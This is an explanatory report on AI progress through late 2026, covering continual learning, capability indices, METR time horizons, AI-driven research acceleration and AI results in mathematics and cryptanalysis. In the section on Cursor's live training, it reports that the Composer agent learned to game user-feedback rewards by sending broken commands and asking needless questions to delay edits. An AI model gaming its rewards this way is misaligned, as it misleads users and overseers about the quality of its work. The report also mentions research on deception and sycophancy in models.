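### Training lessons in

Several research groups are trying to build models that keep learning by updating their weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), from MIT, introduced SEAL, in which a model reads a passage, writes notes on its implications, and is fine-tuned on those notes. The model is then tested on questions about the passage without seeing it, and reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of notes that led to better answers. This raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, about the same as with notes written by the much larger GPT-4.1. But the model still forgot earlier passages as it learned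 new ones.

Test-time training changes some weights while the model is working. Google's Titans design, first published at the turn of 2025, adds a small memory network to the model. As the model reads, it measures how badly the memory network predicts each new piece of information and adjusts the network to reduce that error:

new memory = (1 − forgetting rate) × old memory + update

update = momentum × previous update − step size × gradient of the error

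The gradient shows how changing each weight would affect the error. Surprising information produces a large error, and so a large change to the weights. Momentum carries some of that change into later updates, and the forgetting rate fades older content to make room. Titans handled contexts of more than 2 million tokens, but its memory normally resets with each new text and is mainly a compact way to store a long context.

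Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea by having different parts of a model update at different rates. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slower parts retain useful information for longer. Google tested this design, called Hope, on models of around a billion parameters or fewer, so it's unclear how well it would work in a model as large as the leading ones.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model. A version of test-time training that resets after every input did little to help the model learn new tasks. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved results on financial questions by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain after the model moved on to biology. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour,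 was the steadiest method but was slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was better at replacing them but was sensitive to noisy rewards.

Context and weight updates can also work together. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model a stream of related tasks in each of four settings. For learning in context, they showed it successful attempts at earlier tasks. For learning in weights, they had it try each task 16 times and used reinforcement learning to favour the attempts that scored above average. They always scored the model on a task before it could learn from that task:

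| Setting | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing one software library | 13% | 22% | 33% | 38% |
| Managing files through apps | 58% | 61% | 78% | 75% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 16% | 32% | 53% | 58% |
| Repairing queries to one database | 29% | 33% | 33% | 36% |
| Average | 29% | 37% | 49% | 52% |

Context provided most of the improvement, but it also led the model to submit more and more answers in the database tasks without running a query to check them. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. Another way of updating the weights, based on self-distillation, lowered success on the file tasks from 58% to 45%.

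This experiment also gave the model 16 attempts at each task, with an automatic grader, while an agent at work usually gets only one. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for that situation, which stores past attempts and trains on them repeatedly in the background. On one adversarial task, the system applied lessons to new situations better than in-context learning did, and forgot less. The two experiments favour different methods, so the better choice probably depends on the job.

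### Learning from live use

The programming company Cursor has already trained a model on its customers' daily work. Cursor says it turns people's reactions to its Composer agent into rewards, retrains the model and releases a new version every five hours. The main advantage is that the model learns from real users instead of simulated ones, which would never behave quite like people.

The gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, according to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results. The model also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, by sending broken commands and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits. Somebody has to find and fix such loopholes while customers are using the product.

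Cursor's method improves one shared model and doesn't give each customer an agent that remembers them. Composer might get better at programming in general, but it wouldn't learn why a particular team avoids a certain library. Ordinary new releases have the same limitation and arrive less often. A company could combine frequent training for general skills with written memory for its own preferences.

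### If copies could pool what they learn

Patel also argues that once AI can learn on the job, copies could combine their experience, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. He thinks such a system might quickly become a superintelligence even without better algorithms. Epoch AI similarly expects that millions of digital workers sharing what they learn would gain knowledge much faster than people do. If the 7 million digital workers it estimates each worked eight hours a day, together they would gain 28,000 working years of experience daily.

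No human organisation can share everything its members learn with all of them. A firm with 10,000 employees gains 80,000 hours of experience a day, but most of it stays with the person who had it. Employees can pass on some of it through training and manuals, which takes time on both sides.

Pooling would give the copies an enormous advantage, but it wouldn't make them 10,000 times better, because much of their experience would be repetitive. Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts mistakes by a fifth. An employee who made 100 mistakes on the first day would make about 21 a day after six months. Copies that pooled everything would each be down to about 5 after one day. This assumes that every copy can learn something useful from every hour of the others' work.

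Agents can already pool their experience in a simple way, through written notes. In *Learning on the Job*, memories produced by one model also helped other models, so a company could keep its agents' experience when it switched to a new model. Dreaming combines lessons from many agents, but if 10,000 copies each worked one session a day, a single run could read only 1% of that day's sessions.

Shared notes can also spread bad lessons. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a rule while fixing one type of software bug and then wrongly applies it to another. If copies shared a memory, they might all make that mistake instead of just one. Companies would also be reluctant to pool confidential work with their competitors, so pooling within a single firm will probably come first.

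Greenblatt also expects cost to slow learning on the job. He estimated that a human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and noted that training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for about 3,000 lifetimes. If AI could learn as much as a person from the same experience and computation, developers would already have the hardware for vastly superhuman systems. He concluded that AI must learn less from each example or need more computation to match people. Developers can partly compensate by collecting far more experience than any person could and sharing what is learned with every copy.

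By December 2025, Patel no longer expected a sudden jump. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that developers would release an early form of continual learning in 2026 and that reaching the human level could take another 5 to 10 years. That would give competitors time to catch up, so the first company to make progress wouldn't gain a decisive lead.

Developers are still working on the problem. *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently called continual learning central to the company's research. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

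## How much better each generation is

Because copies learn little on the job, AI improves mainly when developers release new models, and recent releases have brought large gains. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Among models without reasoning, the best score rose by only 6 points a year.

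### How Epoch builds the index

Most benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within one to three years, so no single test can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026. The ECI links many tests together, using a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the three are related by:

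expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's software finds the values that best fit all the results at once. It uses only benchmark scores, so a model's release date and training cost don't affect its rating. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

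These models each held the record when they came out:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 later in November. Epoch's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, pointed to 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of that range, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is just one data point.

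Small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is more capable. Epoch gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

### What 14 points means

OpenAI's GPT-5 came out eleven months after o1-mini and scored about 13 points higher on an earlier version of the index. At their high reasoning settings, o1-mini scored 47% on a mock version of a US school mathematics competition and GPT-5 scored 91%, according to Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of maths problems, o1-mini scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 27%.

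The effect of 14 points depends on the test and on the starting score. Epoch gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, where models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The formula then gives these expected scores:

| Score before | ARC-AGI after 14 more points | WeirdML after 14 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 14% |
| 20% | 83% | 43% |
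| 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 98% |

So a year of progress at the recent rate could nearly solve one test and still leave a model failing most of another.

Success on real projects doesn't closely follow the ECI either. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 achieved the 16.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, although Fable 5 was only 4 or 5 ECI points ahead of them. GPT-5.5 completed fewer projects than Opus 4.8 despite having a slightly higher ECI.

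Scores on FrontierMath have risen much faster than forecast. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September, as he reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). GPT-5 had scored 27% about a year earlier. The benchmark now has almost no room to measure further progress.

### Tasks that take people longer

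METR's time horizon is easier to picture than an index. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the professionals took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

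GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Horizons have been growing faster over time. The first three doubling times here come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) and the last from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026):

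| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's original plot, as of November 2026 | about 4 months | 8 times |

The horizons have become hard to measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best model would reach a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Weeks later METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

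METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work by itself. Agents typically finish several times faster than the people METR timed. Those people had no background in the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knows the code might need much less. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long horizon is therefore evidence of an ability that extra copies of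 an AI can't easily supply.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noisy task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

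Horizons also look much shorter on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from Naam's method, which estimates horizons from ECI scores. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so a large gap is believable.

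### Where the gains come from

Developers have increased the computing power used to train leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The growth comes from spending on training, which rises about 3.5-fold a year, and from chip performance per dollar, which rises about 1.5-fold a year.

Small models are evidence that better methods and data also contribute a lot. In March 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record with an ECI of 144.6. Thirteen months later a small model from Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, scored 145.0 with only about 3 billion active parameters, compared with the 50 billion to 300 billion that Epoch AI guesses for GPT-5. Size can't explain Qwen's score, though Alibaba may have trained it on the answers of larger models. The scores probably overstate Qwen's ability somewhat relative to Gemini's,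 since Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively.

Reasoning is the most visible change since 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures. Three of them, the ECI, METR's horizon and a combined maths index, jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times faster than before. The fourth, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

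Epoch can't say how much of the speed-up comes from longer reasoning, because developers began using more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning within the same few months. The three measures that sped up also focus heavily on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

### Progress with reasoning held constant

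Some of Epoch's older data allows a rough separation. In 2025 it scored several Claude models both with and without written reasoning:

| Model | Released | ECI without reasoning | ECI with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | not offered |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 136.2 | 139.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 136.3 | 140.2 |
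| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 138.1 | 142.5 |

From the first model to the last, the score rose by 12.5 points when the last one could write out its reasoning, and by 8.1 points, about two thirds as much, when it couldn't. Models with the same 32,000-token allowance improved by 3.4 points in seven months, a rate of just under 6 points a year. But these are mid-sized models from one company, and the data stops in September 2025.

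Time horizons suggest that less of the improvement would remain without written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning. It found that GPT-5.5 got half right on questions that take people about three minutes, and that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's horizon doubles about three times a year, so only about a third of the doublings would remain. The comparison is harsh because a model that can't write anything down can't do a long task. The two studies also used different tasks.

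Together these figures suggest that a third to two thirds of the measured gain comes from something other than longer reasoning. The range is rough, and newer models could fall outside it.

### Why points don't convert into copies

Unlike a count of copies, an ECI score can't show how many times better one model is than another, because the scale has no meaningful zero. A model that scores 174 isn't 16% better than GPT-5, which scores 150, in any useful sense. The size of a point is also arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by fixing two models at 130 and 150, and if it had chosen 100 and 200, the same progress would appear as 70 points a year instead of 14.

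The comparison between 14 and 6 points a year still holds after such a change of scale. But it depends on treating every point as an equal step, and a different choice of benchmarks could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

Hours have a similar flaw, though they seem a more natural unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

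The number of copies of an older model needed to match one copy of a newer model depends on the work, and can be anything from one to infinity. Suppose the older model solves 5% of problems, its attempts are independent, and a perfect checker identifies any correct answer. On ARC-AGI, a newer model 14 ECI points higher would score 50%, and the older model would need about 14 attempts per problem to match it. On WeirdML, the same 14 points would raise the score to 14%, which the older model could match with three attempts. If the older model has no chance of solving a problem, no number of copies is enough.

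Tests also become less reliable as models approach and pass human level. A model that goes from 95% to 99.7% on ARC-AGI has improved as much on the ECI scale as one that goes from 5% to 50%, but a few faulty questions could hide the whole gain. If people wrote the answer key, a model may lose marks for finding a better answer than theirs. Time horizons have a stricter limit, because METR needs to know or estimate how long a person would take to complete each task. A task that no person could ever complete has no human time, so the method can't measure the ability to do such tasks, which is what defines a quality superintelligence.

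### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic, for which it had access to internal data and staff. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a speedup of about 1.9 times on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates that into progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

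Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The published graph allows for a smaller acceleration than METR's. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made only that jump and otherwise kept its old pace, but the unreleased models that METR included make that hard to maintain.

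Epoch's public scores are at least consistent with faster progress. The record rose from 162 to 174 between June and November 2026, a rate of about 28 points a year. But measuring from one record-setting model to another exaggerates such rates, and the average over the 15 months since GPT-5 was 19 points a year.

By contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

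By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark isn't a measurement, and AI could contribute a great deal without making the overall trend steeper, for instance if progress would otherwise have slowed. The case for acceleration therefore rests mostly on Anthropic, where the evidence is fairly strong that progress has sped up but weaker on how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

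## Whether models surpass top experts in open-ended work

Most benchmarks consist of questions that people have already answered, so even a perfect score can't show that a model thinks better than the best people. Open-ended work is a better test because it has no answer key and includes choosing the problem and judging the result. In 2026 AI overtook top experts at several parts of this work, most clearly at proving theorems, but it still did worse than capable research staff at others, such as working out which finding matters.

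### What would count as better thinking

A quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. To meet that standard, an AI has to produce a result that experts wouldn't have reached with more time or more people. Finding overnight what an expert would have found in six months is evidence of speed, and working through 10,000 cases that 100 experts could have divided between them is evidence of numbers.

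AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, improved on the best known answers to 23 of 67 mathematical problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), but an expert might have matched any one of those improvements in a few months. At three months each, all 23 would take one expert nearly six years, so AlphaEvolve's advantage was mostly in how many results it produced.

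Evidence that AI thinks better than top experts, and not just faster or in greater numbers, is always indirect, because nobody can rerun the past century with twice as many mathematicians. The most informative cases are AI solutions to problems that many able people worked on for decades, since those people already had plenty of time. It also helps to know how much computation the AI used and what people contributed to the result.

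### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, so the recent rate is over 60 times the earlier average. The previous record for a single year was four. Since these are the problems mathematicians discuss most, neglect can't explain many of the successes.

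djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So AI's results on these problems did not come mainly from refuting conjectures with a single counterexample, which a computer can look for by trying a huge number of candidates.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 gives the best idea of what such results cost. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published papers on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

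Including failed attempts raises the cost. If they used as much computing as the successful ones, each published result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. At $300 an hour, that would pay an expert for between 4 and 36 hours, and few experts could expect to settle a well-known open problem in a working week.

The October figures are more useful than those for the ten results OpenAI announced in August. Willison noted at the time that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems its model had failed to solve. Understanding AI published a guess that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

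A count of solved problems is a crude measure of progress. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that paper submissions had doubled in less than a year in some areas of mathematics, but that the value of AI's contributions was hard to quantify.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that would tightly limit how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that the error is at most roughly the square root of x. For example, there are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, and the estimate should be off by at most a few hundred million.

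AI reached the hypothesis in two steps. The October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error to roughly x to the power 7/8, or 100 trillion in the same example. This limit is weaker than the one in the full hypothesis, but nobody had proved any limit of this kind before. In *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

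Experts have been able to work through this 199-page proof. They found no new concepts in it, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need some. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques. OpenAI says that this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

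The full proof followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets software check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had run several checking programs on it by the next day, and all the programs accepted it. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a family of related functions.

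Alpöge contributed a good deal. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started the work in an easier area of mathematics, then directed it towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a key suggestion and, Alpöge wrote, "far outpaced" him. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what a top expert and a model can do together than of what the model could do alone.

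The length of the code gives a rough minimum for the computing involved. At ten tokens a line, 17 million lines are about 170 million tokens, which one copy of a model would take 19 days to write at Claude Fable 5.2's speed. Any failed attempts would add to that total.

Mathematicians can't yet say how good the ideas in the proof are. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version reached more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Experts told Quanta that his short outline made no sense to them. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reports that on very early analysis the proof seems to draw on the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body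 of modern theory that connects number theory to the study of symmetry. People built that theory, but using it to prove the Riemann hypothesis could still have taken a major new idea.

Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it. If it holds up, a person reached the same result at about the same time, so the problem was within human reach. If it fails, 167 years of unsuccessful attempts remain fairly strong evidence that more time and more people weren't enough.

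### Two surprises in theoretical computer science

Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true. AI has also overturned expert beliefs, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has switches that are each on or off, and conditions that each involve three switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. With 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ settings to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the hypothesis held that every method's running time must still grow by at least some fixed percentage with each added switch.

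In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that break this rule. The percentage added by each new switch shrinks towards zero as the puzzles grow. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that the two companies' models reached the result independently. Anthropic says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The company's paper, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), has a label saying that AI generated most of the text and that the human contributors understand "some parts" of it.

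This is a clearer case of AI working alone than the Riemann proof, but it is harder to compare with what people could have done. Many researchers built their own results on the hypothesis, so probably few of them spent years trying to refute it. If so, the fact that nobody refuted it is weak evidence that nobody could have. Lance Fortnow (2026) adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people were evidently capable of finding the argument once somebody knew that the hypothesis was false.

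The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that even its best version tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches or conditions. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The result's value is theoretical, because many proofs that other problems are hard relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

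The other surprise was about multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The usual method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. Over decades, researchers had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true limit to be 2. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the limit is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, an exponent of 9/4 lowers the count from a trillion steps to a billion, ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous.

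Trial and error could in principle find a faster method, since a program can test each candidate. But the second half of OpenAI's result is a proof that no method can beat 9/4, and trial and error couldn't produce that because the proof has to cover infinitely many methods that nobody has written down.

### Breaking a signature scheme

Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in codes, resembles mathematics in that a claimed attack is much easier to check than to find. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and nobody had yet deployed it. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, and its designers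 withdrew it the next day.

The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. That sum would pay an expert for about 330 hours, or eight working weeks, so the model's budget was modest compared with two years of review. But reviewers of such schemes usually have many candidates to examine, and perhaps nobody had spent eight full weeks on this line of attack.

The number of copies probably helped too. The budget comes to nearly $1,700 an hour, whereas an hour of continuous output from one copy of GPT-6 Astra costs about $8. Even if Mythos Preview cost several times as much per token, many copies must have been working at once. The researcher also supplied some judgment about what was worth finding. Willison quotes a prompt reminding the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

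### Persuading people

Persuasion can't be checked like a proof, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds or give money. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The comparison with canvassers is the more informative of the two, because canvassers raise donations for a living and the outcome was actual money. Still, a model might persuade better because it understands people better, or because it has a relevant fact ready for every objection and can write it out in seconds. Giving the human experts unlimited time and a research assistant for each reply would help to separate these explanations. If the experts caught up, the model's advantage would be mostly speed and knowledge.

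### Research and professional work

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong reports that no model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses had little to do with technical skill. The last one makes extra copies of a model less useful, because an operator can't rely on the model to choose the best of 100 drafts.

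Epoch is a single organisation with its own house style, and its staff set the standard, so another employer might have been more generous. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But matching Epoch's own staff is a far lower bar than surpassing the world's best researchers, and the models still fell short of it in the same month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. However, Alpöge used an internal model for that proof, and it may be stronger than those Epoch tested.

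### Finding good research ideas and recognising them

AI safety research shows a similar contrast within one field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each fault had a score the agents could try to lower. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

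Agents can win this way without having better ideas on average. Suppose 28 people contribute one idea each, while agents try 1,000 ideas that are typically somewhat worse. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of the 28 will usually be about 2.0 standard deviations above the human average, and the best of the 1,000 will be about 3.2 above the agents' average. Even if the agents' average is half a standard deviation lower, their best idea will still be about 2.7 above the human average and win. But the agents must be able to identify their best idea, which is easy when every idea gets a reliable score.

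Choosing between research proposals before anyone has carried them out is much harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of safety proposals that experts had compared. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026), a November rerun, found that two newer models scored near 50%, the level expected from guessing, and one scored lower.

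The test has only 92 pairs, so random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The results therefore can't establish that newer models are worse at this than older ones, or even that the best model was better than guessing. They do make it unlikely that any of these models matched the human figure of 77%.

A small difference in judgment matters a great deal when there are many ideas to choose from. Imagine a knockout tournament in which a judge compares proposals two at a time and the better one should go through. To win, the best proposal has to survive every round:

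| Number of proposals | Chosen at random | Judge right 60% of the time | Judge right 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 32 | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 7% |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because the best proposal should be easy to tell from a terrible one. Even so, a developer who generates 1,000 research proposals and lets a judge with 60% accuracy choose will almost never carry out the best one. The experts wouldn't do very well by this method either.

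### Why checking makes such a difference

AI is strongest where an automatic check can reward good attempts in training and pick them out afterwards. Research taste has no such check, because it may take years to find out whether a research direction was worthwhile, and experts comparing the same two proposals disagree about a quarter of the time.

People have so far supplied most of the questions in mathematics, including the lists of open problems and the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in August that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics. That would require deciding which objects are worth defining and which questions about them are worth asking, and no proof checker can score those decisions.

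Even in mathematics, a computer can confirm only that a proof is valid, and somebody still has to check that it answers the intended question. A website called Left to Solve invites people to point their AI agents at 45,232 open problems, and news coverage credited it with 2,616 solutions. According to Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), many of the entries accepted by the site's checker turned out to address the wrong question. For instance, if whoever translated a conjecture about networks into code forgot to exclude the network with no points, an agent might "refute" the conjecture with that empty network.

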